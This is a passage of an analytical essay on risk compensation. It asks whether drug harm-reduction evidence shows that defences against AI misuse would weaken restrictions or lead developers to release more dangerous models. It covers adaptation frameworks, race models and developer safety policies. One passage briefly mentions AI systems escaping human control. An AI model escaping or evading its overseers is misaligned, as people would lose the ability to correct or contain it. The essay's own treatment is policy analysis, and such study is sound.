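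But the possible consequences of a finding don't affect whether it is true, and some critics, such as R Street, were careless about whether the findings were true. The better criticisms apply equally to studies with welcome results. Anyone who rejects Doleac and Mukherjee's estimates because the dates of naloxone laws are a poor guide to who had the drug should also doubt Rees and colleagues' finding that such laws reduced deaths.

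Eight years later, *Filter* wrote that Alexeev's re-analysis "refutes" the paper. The re-analysis may refute the estimate for emergency visits, but it could not show how people who carry naloxone behave.

Hostility can also distort the published evidence. Suppose a programme has no effect on drug use and 20 teams study it. By chance, about 10 will find a small increase and 10 a small decrease. If half of the teams that found an increase don't publish because they want to avoid abuse, readers will see 10 studies with decreases and 5 with increases, and will conclude that the programme reduces drug use. Opponents who suspect this then have a better reason to distrust the field.

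Supporters of harm reduction have moral feelings too. *Minors, moral psychology, and the harm reduction debate*, a paper about tobacco, argues that people who favour safer nicotine products for teenagers are often angry that policy abandons those most likely to smoke, and that they find arguments for their position afterwards. In the paper's account, opponents who feel disgust at exposing low-risk teenagers to nicotine at all do the same.

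### Telling an empirical objection from a moral one

MacCoun's suggestion, first made in 1998, is to ask opponents up to three questions, stopping at the first "no":

1. If new evidence showed that needle exchange reduced total harm, would you still oppose it?
2. If it reduced harm and drug use did not increase, would you still oppose it?
3. Would you oppose drug use even if it were completely harmless?

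Someone who stops at the first question has an empirical objection to the programme, which a good enough estimate of deaths and infections should settle. Someone who stops at the second wants fewer people to use drugs and needs evidence about use. Someone who answers "yes" to all three has a moral objection that no such study can answer. A person could also answer "yes" twice and then "no", for instance because they think it wrong to help with an activity as long as it does any harm.

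The questions are hypothetical, and people may be more flexible in their answers than in their behaviour. MacCoun observes that even people with firm moral positions tend to argue from consequences, because such arguments persuade others. He also suggests that people defending a sacred value pay little attention to how much harm results. Neither his surveys nor the studies by Wylie and colleagues gave participants real evidence about a programme and then asked them again, so they don't show how many people would change their minds.

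A stricter test is to ask people, before a study begins, what specific result would change their minds. An opponent of needle exchange might say, "I would accept a programme if injecting rose by less than 5% over three years and overdose deaths did not rise." This commits the opponent to a standard, and researchers can use it to work out how large a study they need. An opponent who later rejects the result should be able to point to a flaw in the study that would have mattered just as much if the result had gone the other way. Supporters can take the same test by saying whether they would change how exchanges work, or close them, if Packham's estimate held up after accounting for when fentanyl reached each county.

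By this test, the law that Shalala applied in 1998 stated an empirical objection, because it specified the findings that would lift the ban, whereas the House vote that followed set no such condition. The 2025 order asks for "adequate outcomes", but neither the order nor its guidance specifies a result that would make a needle exchange eligible for funding again.

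## How far the drug evidence applies to dangerous AI capabilities

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether better defences against dangerous AI capabilities encourage misuse or weaken restrictions, so the closest evidence comes from safeguards for drug use, driving and sex. Its value depends on whether defences against AI misuse resemble those safeguards.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

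Bernardi and colleagues trace the harm from an AI system through five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Capability restriction works at the first two stages. For example, a company might train a model to refuse certain requests, or release it only to selected customers. Societal adaptation works at the last three. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider damage.

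In one of their examples, a criminal tries to break into an arms manufacturer's computers by using AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. As avoidance, the company could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find. As defence, it could train staff to spot such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it could keep false documents on its servers to mislead a thief. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account by one of the researchers, applies the same steps to financial scams, where the remedy might be insurance or compensation for victims.

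The effects of the three steps multiply. Suppose that avoidance prevents 20% of attempts, defence halves the share that succeed, and remedy cuts the damage from each success by 30%. Harm then falls by 72%, to 28% of its old level (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28).

This calculation and Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation both assume that the number of people with the capability stays the same. That assumption is sensible for classifying policies, but it leaves out the effect that critics worry about. If good defences led a government to drop its restrictions, and four times as many criminals then used the capability, harm would be 12% higher than before anyone adapted.

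Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction. Their main concern about their paper is that readers will take it as a call to put less emphasis on restriction, and they warn that adaptation should not give developers licence to take risks. Their warning is advice to governments and companies and provides no evidence of what either would do.

The categories used for AI adaptation also differ from those of drug policy. Avoidance, one form of adaptation, includes criminal penalties, so a law against AI-assisted fraud counts as adaptation, whereas in drug policy a law against heroin counts as prohibition.

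### The earlier cases beside AI misuse

| Safeguard | Who bears the remaining risk | How noticeable the protection is | What drives the behaviour | Measured change | Did a ban stay in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Drivers, passengers and people outside the car | High | Speed, convenience | No clear change in deaths outside the car | Driving was legal |
| Compulsory car insurance | Drivers and the people they hit | Low while driving | Speed, convenience | More road deaths in one analysis, no clear change in another | Driving was legal |
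| Needle exchange | Mostly users | High | Dependence, pleasure | No rise in injecting in a randomised trial; more overdose deaths in one county study, perhaps because of fentanyl | Yes |
| Naloxone | Mostly users | High, but unpleasant when used | Dependence, pleasure | No clear change in injecting; a disputed rise in emergency visits | Yes |
| Consumption sites | Mostly users | High | Dependence, pleasure | No large change found; small ones undetectable | Yes, outside the site |
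| HPV vaccine | Girls and their partners | Low | Pleasure, intimacy | Almost none in the best study | No ban on the behaviour |
| HIV treatment in the 1990s | Patients and their partners | High | Pleasure, intimacy | More than twice as many partners in one study, partly because patients recovered | No general ban |
| PrEP | Users and their partners | High | Pleasure, intimacy | Less condom use | No general ban |
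| Take-home opioids in British Columbia | Patients and anyone who gets their tablets | High | Dependence, pleasure | More hospital admissions, cause unclear | Relaxed for small amounts from 2023 to 2026 |
| Defences against AI misuse | Victims of an attack | Often low until an attack fails | Money, ideology, malice | Not yet measured | Many misuses are crimes; limits on access vary |

AI misuse most resembles car insurance and early HIV treatment in who bears the risk, because in all three much of the harm can fall on other people. Some of the largest estimated changes in behaviour come from those two cases, although the evidence for both is disputed. They would be a worrying precedent if defences against AI misuse protected the attacker, as insurance protects the driver.

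### Protecting the victim

Naloxone gives heroin users less to fear from heroin, but a spam filter doesn't give scammers less to fear from phishing, because a phishing email doesn't hurt its sender. The cost of an attack, the chance that it will fail and the chance of getting caught deter scammers, and good defences should increase all three.

A person who attacks for money has a reason to try when

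*p* × *G* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain if the attack succeeds, and *c* is the cost of trying, including the risk of punishment. Suppose an attack costs $20, succeeds one time in 100 and brings in $5,000 when it works. The expected gain is $50, so the attack is worth trying. If better defences cut the chance of success to one in 500, the expected gain falls to $10 and the attacker should give up.

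The scammer could send more emails to make up the loss, but if extra emails were profitable, they were already worth sending before the filter improved. The exception is a scammer who works only as much as needed to earn a fixed income.

Deterrence is weaker if AI makes attacks very cheap. At $1 an attempt, the scammer in the example would carry on even if only one attempt in 500 succeeded, although the defences would still stop four-fifths of the attacks that used to succeed. A terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible may also carry on despite a low chance of success, so defences against terrorism have to work mainly by stopping attacks rather than deterring them.

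The victims are also better off than pedestrians in the seat-belt case, because a spam filter protects the victims themselves. If it blocks 90% of phishing emails, attackers have to send ten times as many to get the same number through.

The evidence on risk compensation applies more directly to potential victims. Employees who trust a phishing filter may become less careful about what they click on. Suppose that without the filter, employees would fall for five of 100 phishing emails. If the filter lets only ten through, they would have to fall for half of those for the company to be no safer. Nothing in the seat-belt or PrEP studies suggests that people become that much less careful.

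It also applies to people who cause harm by accident. Bernardi and colleagues include cases where institutions rely too heavily on AI to make decisions. A hospital with good audits and backup systems might let an AI make more treatment decisions, as an insured driver might take more risks on the road. This is close to true moral hazard, because the managers would get the savings while patients would bear much of the remaining risk.

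Some remedies could even help attackers. If insurance reimburses ransom payments, companies may pay more readily to recover their files, which would raise the attacker's expected gain. Backups have the opposite effect, because a company that can restore its own files has less reason to pay.

### Attackers who change their methods

Scammers can rewrite an email until it gets past a filter, whereas HIV does not adapt to clean needles. A trial of a new defence may therefore overstate its lasting benefit. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of phishing emails at first but only 60% once attackers have adjusted. If the number of attempts stays the same, four times as many emails now get through. Attempts would also need to rise by only 150%, rather than 900%, to cancel the filter's benefit.

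Attackers can also move to easier targets, which can mislead a study that compares protected and unprotected organisations. Suppose criminals attack two groups of organisations 50 times each per year. The first group improves its security, and 20 of its attacks move to the second. The first group now faces 30 attacks a year and the second 70. A difference-in-differences analysis would give an estimate of 40 attacks prevented, although the total is still 100. If the second group consists of hospitals, total harm may have risen.

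The history of computer security gives some reason to think that defenders can keep up. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

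Kapoor and Narayanan add that free automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale no human could match, and that defenders benefited most because they had fuller access to their own systems. But these tools leave much of an attack to a person, and an AI system that carried out the whole attack would help unskilled attackers more than the old tools did. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended.

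### Rare disasters and average effects

An overdose usually kills at most one person, so researchers can learn a lot by counting deaths. A single AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon might kill thousands or millions, and researchers may learn little about such an event from a safeguard's average effect.

Suppose that ordinary AI-assisted attacks cause 1,000 units of harm a year, and that each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that causes a million units. Expected harm is 2,000 units a year, half of it from the disaster. New defences halve the harm from ordinary attacks, but they also make the government complacent, which doubles the yearly chance of disaster. Expected harm rises to 2,500 units a year. But there is a 96% chance that no disaster happens in the next 20 years. Anyone who measured the results over that time would probably conclude that the defences had halved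 the harm.

This is a strong reason not to apply the small average offsets from drug policy to the worst AI risks, and a reason to invest in defences that limit the damage from a disaster. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. If such measures cut the disaster's damage by 60%, its expected harm would fall from 1,000 to 800 units a year, even though its probability had doubled.

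The numbers here are invented, and nobody has good ones. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis because there is no set of similar past events to learn from. They therefore oppose using such estimates to justify restricting people's freedom. The same reasoning counts equally against confident claims that adaptation would have only a small offset.

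### Safeguards added to a ban

Nearly all the drug safeguards were added to prohibition. The evidence suggests that governments can make drug use safer without causing a large increase in it, as long as the drugs remain illegal. We can infer much less from it about what would happen if safeguards replaced the ban. British Columbia came closest to testing this, but its results were too imprecise to settle the question.

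The drug evidence therefore gives some support to adapting to dangerous AI capabilities while restricting access to them, but almost none to adapting instead of restricting access. Fraud, hacking and terrorism would stay illegal either way, so the dispute is about who should have access to the capabilities.

Relaxing limits on access to AI models could also be harder to reverse than relaxing a drug law. British Columbia partly reversed its drug decriminalisation within a year and a half. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run it, nobody can recall the copies.

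### Whether adaptation weakens support for restriction

Governments could use better defences as a reason to drop restrictions. Climate policy offers some evidence, because people have long worried that sea walls or geoengineering would reduce support for cutting emissions. *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015) sets out two opposing predictions. Under the "risk compensation" hypothesis, people who hear about a remedy become less concerned about the cause. Under the "risk salience" hypothesis, hearing about the remedy reminds people of the danger and makes them want to do more about the cause.

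Geoengineering should be the more tempting substitute, because it could cool the planet without any cut in emissions. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,509 Americans. Everyone read a short explanation of global warming. The researchers randomly assigned them to read nothing more, a message about cutting emissions, a balanced description of spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, or both the message and the description. Participants then rated eight climate policies, such as a carbon tax.

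Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on support for these policies. Support was 0.05 standard deviations higher among people who read both messages than among those who read neither. The reported *p*-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.01 to +0.12, so a noticeable fall in support is unlikely in that group. People who read about geoengineering also became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emissions cuts.

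People gave these survey answers minutes after reading a text that described both the risks and the benefits of geoengineering, and politicians may present it in a less balanced way. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* (2024) describes an experiment that tested three ways of presenting geoengineering. Support for cutting emissions fell only when the text called it a "great solution" that left little more to do. For AI, this suggests that telling people about defences is less likely to weaken support for restrictions than telling them that defences have solved the problem.

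Fear of this effect can also do harm. Antoan and colleagues cite experimental games, played for money, in which people making policy decisions expected others to relax their efforts if geoengineering was available. This expectation discouraged them from using geoengineering, although the study found no evidence that participants did relax their efforts. A government that wrongly expects adaptation to backfire could likewise leave hospitals undefended.

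The evidence on adaptation itself is mixed but not alarming. *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* (Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues, 2026) combined two surveys with 27,910 respondents in nine countries. People supported both adapting to climate change and cutting emissions, and liked specific adaptation policies slightly more. The surveys don't show whether support for one reduces support for the other.

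In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) showed 2,182 Germans information about climate risks, then gave them €10 each to divide between cutting emissions and adaptation in Germany. A greater sense of near-term risk to Germany led people to give more to adaptation, while a greater sense of long-term global risk led them to give more to cutting emissions. More for one meant less for the other, so the experiment could not show whether people would support more of both. But governments have limited budgets too. After an AI-assisted attack on a local hospital, voters might want to spend more on protecting hospitals, even if that left less for overseeing AI developers.

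In *Does mitigation shape adaptation?*, Lee, Yang and Blok found a positive correlation between climate mitigation and adaptation policies in European cities. Cities where climate change is a priority are likely to adopt both, so the correlation doesn't show that either encourages the other. But it fits the argument by Jebari and colleagues that a government can strengthen one policy while adding another.

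Most of this evidence is about the public, but the main danger may come from other groups. SRM360 notes that the opinion studies don't show how companies, interest groups or governments would react. It also says that opponents of strict emissions cuts have promoted adaptation and carbon removal as alternatives, though it is hard to tell how much this has delayed the cuts. It seems plausible that companies that dislike AI restrictions could similarly argue that good defences have made the restrictions unnecessary, even if the public remained worried about dangerous capabilities.

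Emissions cuts impose costs on much of the population, which makes an alternative attractive. Restrictions on AI models, by contrast, fall first on a few companies, while adaptation requires public money and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan think this helps explain why the US government has done so little to prepare and why restricting companies is tempting. They also argue that restrictions distract from more reliable defences. So restrictions could weaken adaptation, rather than the reverse, if a government that has restricted a capability sees less need to prepare for when the restriction fails. Nobody appears to have tested that claim either.

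### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for prioritising resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. One of their arguments is that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email, for example, could produce an advertisement or a phishing attempt. A strict limit would block both, while email filters and browser warnings work when the attack reaches its victim, whether or not the attacker used AI.

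Their other main argument is that restrictions don't last. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, and the cost keeps falling. In their later essay they say that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep a dangerous capability out of reach, governments would need ever more intrusive controls, such as licences for new models and limits on open release. A country that had relied on those controls would have few other defences if a single leak or a cheaper training method defeated them. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

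In a 2025 paper summarised by Toner, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should keep some AI capabilities away from malicious users because even one attack could be catastrophic. They say that advanced AI could help terrorists release new biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure, and that society cannot yet reliably prevent such attacks. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards in the models themselves.

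Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without controlling AI. These are good ideas, but they would need a much higher success rate than a spam filter does. A spam filter that misses one email in ten is still useful, but if ten groups each tried to release a pandemic virus and screening missed one, the result could still be a catastrophe.

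Toner accepts that the threat is real but thinks indefinite restriction is the wrong response. The first model with a given capability may be extremely expensive to train, but matching it soon becomes much cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner therefore recommends delaying access for a limited time and using this "adaptation buffer" to build defences.

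Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the computers of 1,000 hospitals, and engineers can fix it at 100 hospitals a month. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers have 1,000 targets. A six-month delay leaves them with 400, provided the engineers start work immediately. If nobody fixes anything, the delay only postpones the attacks. In this case restriction and adaptation each make the other more useful, contrary to what critics of adaptation fear.

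The result depends on how long the defence takes to build. If replacing the hospitals' equipment would take five years, a six-month delay would protect few of them, and the case for withholding the capability for as long as possible would be much stronger. The delay may also be short. Toner wrote in 2025 that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a gaming chip only a couple of years later. The gap of a few months that Kapoor and Narayanan describe is a better guide to what can be done by well-equipped attackers, who don't need the model to fit on a laptop.

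Toner warns that adaptation could fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together, and is less hopeful that it would work against AI systems that escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that danger speculative and expect many of the same defences to help. But they acknowledge that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain.

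## Whether protection would lead AI developers to release more dangerous models

Each AI developer decides what to release, when and to whom, within whatever limits a government sets. Once hospitals have secured their computers and health agencies have stockpiled vaccines, a company might release a model it would otherwise have held back. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on when safety work is self-defeating, gives a possible example. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more reliable, and this may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

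Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers, as it does in the car accidents that compulsory insurance covers. Whether better defences change what a company releases depends on how much of that harm it expects to pay for.

### The developer's calculation

A developer that cares only about profit gains from releasing a model when

*B* > *v* × *H*

where *B* is the developer's gain, *H* is the expected harm to everyone, and *v* is the share of that harm the developer expects to bear through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A developer with several models to choose from will release the one with the largest *B* − *vH*.

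Take a developer with three models, only one of which it will release. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Model | Developer's gain | Expected harm | Expected harm after public defences halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Strong | 70 | 70 | 35 |
| Strongest | 90 | 200 | 100 |

Its choice depends on *v*. In the last column, the developer's gain stands for the whole benefit to society.

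| Share of harm the developer bears | Release before the defences | Release after | Change in harm | Change in benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Modest | Strong | 20 to 35 | 20 to 35 |
| 20% | Strong | Strongest | 70 to 100 | 0 to −10 |
| 1% | Strongest | Strongest | 200 to 100 | −110 to −10 |

The developer that pays for all the harm switches to a more dangerous model, and harm rises by 75%. The switch more than offsets the protection, but society is still better off because the stronger model is worth an extra $30 million and harm rises by only $15 million. Bernardi and colleagues hope for something like this. They point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder bioterrorists, but would also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. Good defences would let more people use such knowledge safely.

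The developer that pays for 1% of the harm was already releasing the strongest model, so the defences give it almost no new reason to change and deliver their full benefit. A small offset therefore does not show that a developer is being careful.

The worst result comes from the developer that pays for 20%. It cares enough about harm to hold back the strongest model at first, but not enough to keep holding it back once the defences are in place. Society would have been better off without the defences, and better still with them if the developer had kept to the strong model.

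A limit on expected harm can have the same effect as liability. Suppose the developer pays for none of the harm, but a regulator forbids any release with expected harm above $100 million. The developer first releases the strong model, which has an expected harm of $70 million. Defences then halve the harm from each model, which brings the strongest model down to the limit. The developer releases that model instead, and expected harm rises to $100 million. If the regulator had banned the strongest model by name, expected harm would have fallen to $35 million.

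### Reducing harm and moving its cost

A liability cap or a bailout lowers *v* but leaves *H* unchanged. If a government cut the developer's share from 100% to 1% without building any defences, the developer would switch from the modest model to the strongest, and harm would rise tenfold. This is moral hazard in the strict sense. A phishing filter or a vaccine lowers *H*, so harm rises overall only if the riskier behaviour it encourages outweighs that reduction.

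Some measures could do either. For example, a public fund that compensates victims reduces their losses. If the fund then recovers the money from the developer, *v* stays the same, but if the fund pays in the developer's place, it is a bailout.

Even without a cap, a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion causes a disaster that costs $100 billion, its owners lose at most $10 billion. Vaccines that cut the cost of the disaster to $50 billion wouldn't reduce what the owners stand to lose, so they would give the owners no financial reason to take more risk. A defence that halved the chance of the disaster would also halve the owners' expected loss, which might lead them to take more risk. For the worst disasters, measures that limit the damage therefore seem less likely to be offset by greater risk-taking than measures that make the disaster rarer.

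### Banks and nuclear operators

In some ways, banks resemble AI developers more than drug users do, because they are companies that compete for profit and their failures hurt outsiders. Deposit insurance protects customers if their bank fails, so they have less reason to avoid a reckless bank.

In the early twentieth century, eight American states insured deposits at banks they had chartered, while national banks in the same states remained uninsured. The economists Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski used this difference to study how insurance affected risk. Depositors punished uninsured banks that looked weak, but paid little attention to the condition of insured ones. Insured banks drew deposits from uninsured rivals and expanded their lending while farm prices were high during the First World War. When prices fell, the insured banking systems collapsed with especially heavy losses.

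Comparing banks in the same state removes much of the effect of local conditions, since both kinds of bank faced the same fall in crop prices. It doesn't remove all selection, because a banker who wanted to take risks could have sought a state charter to get the insurance. But the result is what we would expect from moral hazard, and the change in depositors' behaviour shows how the insurance could have caused it.

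Since 1957, American law has limited nuclear operators' liability for accidents. In principle, this should weaken their reason to prevent the worst accidents. This effect is hard to test because serious accidents are rare and the limit applies nationwide, leaving no uncapped American operators for comparison. Operators also have other reasons to be careful, since a meltdown destroys their own reactor and regulators inspect plants closely.

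Deposit insurance changed who paid when a bank failed, but it did not make bad loans any safer. Bailouts and liability caps for AI developers would likewise change who pays for a failure, so the history of banking is a good reason to oppose them. It is weak evidence about whether defending hospitals would make those developers reckless, because a well-defended hospital is harder to attack.

### How safety work can increase danger

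An offset can also occur when a developer bears the full harm itself. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a developer that would lose everything in a catastrophe. People outside the company do an amount of safety work *S*, and the developer then chooses how capable a model to release, *C*. Its expected payoff is

(chance of no catastrophe) × (*C* + *w*)

where *w* is how much the developer prefers a world without the model to a catastrophe.

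If the chance of no catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), which fits the essay's assumptions, the developer's best choice is *C* = *S* − *w*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *w*. The table uses *w* = 1. In the last column, the developer has no use for a capability above 3.

| Safety work | Capability released | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe if capability stops at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
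| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 26% |
| 30 | 29 | 62% | 10% |

With little safety work, the model is too dangerous to be worth releasing, so there is no chance of catastrophe. More safety work makes a release worthwhile, which creates some risk. Further safety work keeps raising that risk if the developer always gains from more capability, but eventually lowers it if the developer stops gaining.

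The essay compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes. But once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly. Racing drivers, by contrast, can win by going slightly faster. The evidence that riskier behaviour offsets much of the benefit of safety measures is apparently especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series.

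AI companies competing for customers seem closer to the racing driver than to the airline, although the essay takes no position on how large the effect is for AI. The essay's result also depends on timing, because safety work by outsiders simply reduces the danger if the developer has already settled its plans. A developer that expects this work could cut its own safety budget in response, which the essay leaves out of this calculation.

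### Races between rivals

Competing developers also fear losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level each turn. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version improves its chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely, which gives a state at a lower level a reason to wait.

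Losing the race is bad, but a disaster is worse. Stafford and colleagues use the term "enmity" for the harm from losing as a fraction of the harm from a disaster.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and each state has a one-in-four chance per turn of moving up a level. The cautious version causes a disaster 5% of the time and succeeds 45% of the time. The powerful version ends the race 95% of the time, in either success or disaster. Solving the model with these values gives the following results when both states are at level 2.

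| Chance that the powerful version causes a disaster when used | Version both states deploy | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Cautious | 9% |
| 20% | Powerful | 21% |
| 8% | Powerful | 8% |

Reducing the powerful version's risk from 22% to 20% more than doubles the chance that the race ends in disaster, because both states switch to that version. Researchers would have to reduce the risk to about 8% to bring the chance of disaster back to its original level.

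The proof of this backfire requires the cautious version to be fairly safe and moderately effective, since otherwise nobody would choose it. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using the powerful version already, in which case making it safer only helps. The danger is greatest when rivals are still choosing the cautious version.

The jump in the table is sudden partly because the states have so few versions to choose from. With a wider range, they would probably shift towards riskier versions more gradually. The general result is fairly robust, however. Stafford and colleagues also find it with more than two competitors, and when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it.

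They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety findings until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making the less powerful version safer. The same logic could apply to public defences if they made a company's most powerful model slightly less likely to cause a disaster. But the theoretical model assumes that competing companies suffer badly from the disaster. A company that expected other people to bear the harm might never have held back.

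### Whether companies would slow down

In two economic models of competing companies, whether protection encourages risk-taking depends on the kind of protection. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each permanently stop development. When the firms can see what each other is doing, they stop no later than the point where the percentage gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. For example, they stop if another step would raise profits by 3% and add a 4% risk of disaster, but if defences cut that risk to 2%, they continue, which is the offsetting increase in risk-taking that critics of adaptation fear.

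In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and restart. They also add a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, which could represent progress in safety research or institutional preparedness. There is no risk of disaster until the leading firm's capability passes the threshold.

Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant *λ* whenever capability is above the threshold. Then:

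- if *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain an agreement to stay at the threshold;
- if *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep pace with safety;
- if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace is stable and racing at all times is not.

Suppose *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.45. When safety progress is slow (*g* = 0.5), the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. *λ* is below both, so the firms race. When progress is faster (*g* = 0.8), the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4. *λ* is now above both, and the firms can keep pace with safety, because they gain less from getting ahead of defences when those defences improve quickly.

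A defence that lowers *λ*, making it less dangerous to exceed the threshold, has the opposite effect and makes racing more attractive. So funding hospitals to fix software flaws as fast as new models can find them might encourage restraint, while a measure that only helped companies survive their own recklessness might discourage it. But the model assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is. Cooperation also becomes harder if firms can hide what they have built until release.

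If companies race hard whatever the danger, safety measures may do little to speed them up or slow them down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. They get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months when left to race, but would take 69 months under a common speed rule that served their joint interests.

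Gan attributes most of this gap to competition for the prize, and a smaller part to each company ignoring the risk it imposes on the others. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that covered safety controls and audits but did not limit speed. In Gan's model, such an accord doesn't slow the race, because each company gains as much from going faster as it would without one.

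Safety work still helps in Gan's model. If every company had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety instead of a twentieth, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If the companies coordinated on speed, it would fall to 4.1%. These figures depend heavily on the scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by forecasters, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. The model is therefore better for comparing policies than for estimating how strongly real companies respond to danger.

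There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race, under three levels of private risk. Falling behind led to unsafe choices. This fits a prediction by Stafford and colleagues that a capable competitor who is behind may cut corners, especially against a bitter rival. But the participants were not running companies with lawyers, investors and regulators, so AI developers may behave differently.

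### What developers have committed to

Two leading developers have policies that let competitors' behaviour affect their own standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its earlier policy had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if careful companies pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

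In the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic also promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed. This promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

OpenAI announced a similar clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the framework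 containing its safety requirements remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Both companies are reasoning about marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what others have already released. This reasoning can be sensible for one company but lead to a bad outcome when several follow it. Suppose that any one of three similar models would create a 5% yearly chance of a major attack, and that each further model would add half a percentage point. Once one company has released its model, the other two can each truthfully say that theirs adds very little. With all three models available, the yearly chance is 6%, whereas it would have been zero if all three companies had held back.

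OpenAI's condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because half a percentage point might not count as a meaningful increase. Anthropic has added procedural checks. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The company must also analyse its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These steps make the reasoning easier for outsiders to criticise, but the decision stays within the company.

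These clauses are about rivals, but public defences could also affect releases because some of Anthropic's standards refer to harm as well as to what a model can do. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Better vaccines or better screening of DNA orders could help developers make that argument, even if the model had not changed.

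Anthropic's plans leave less room for this. The company says it will maintain or strengthen its existing protections against weapons misuse, which include filters that block dangerous requests and controls on who can bypass them. Most of the likely measures it lists for the industry are also things developers do themselves, such as detecting misuse and preventing theft. An outside defence might therefore help justify a release, but the policy does not make it an automatic substitute for safeguards on the model.

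### Delay as restraint or as permission

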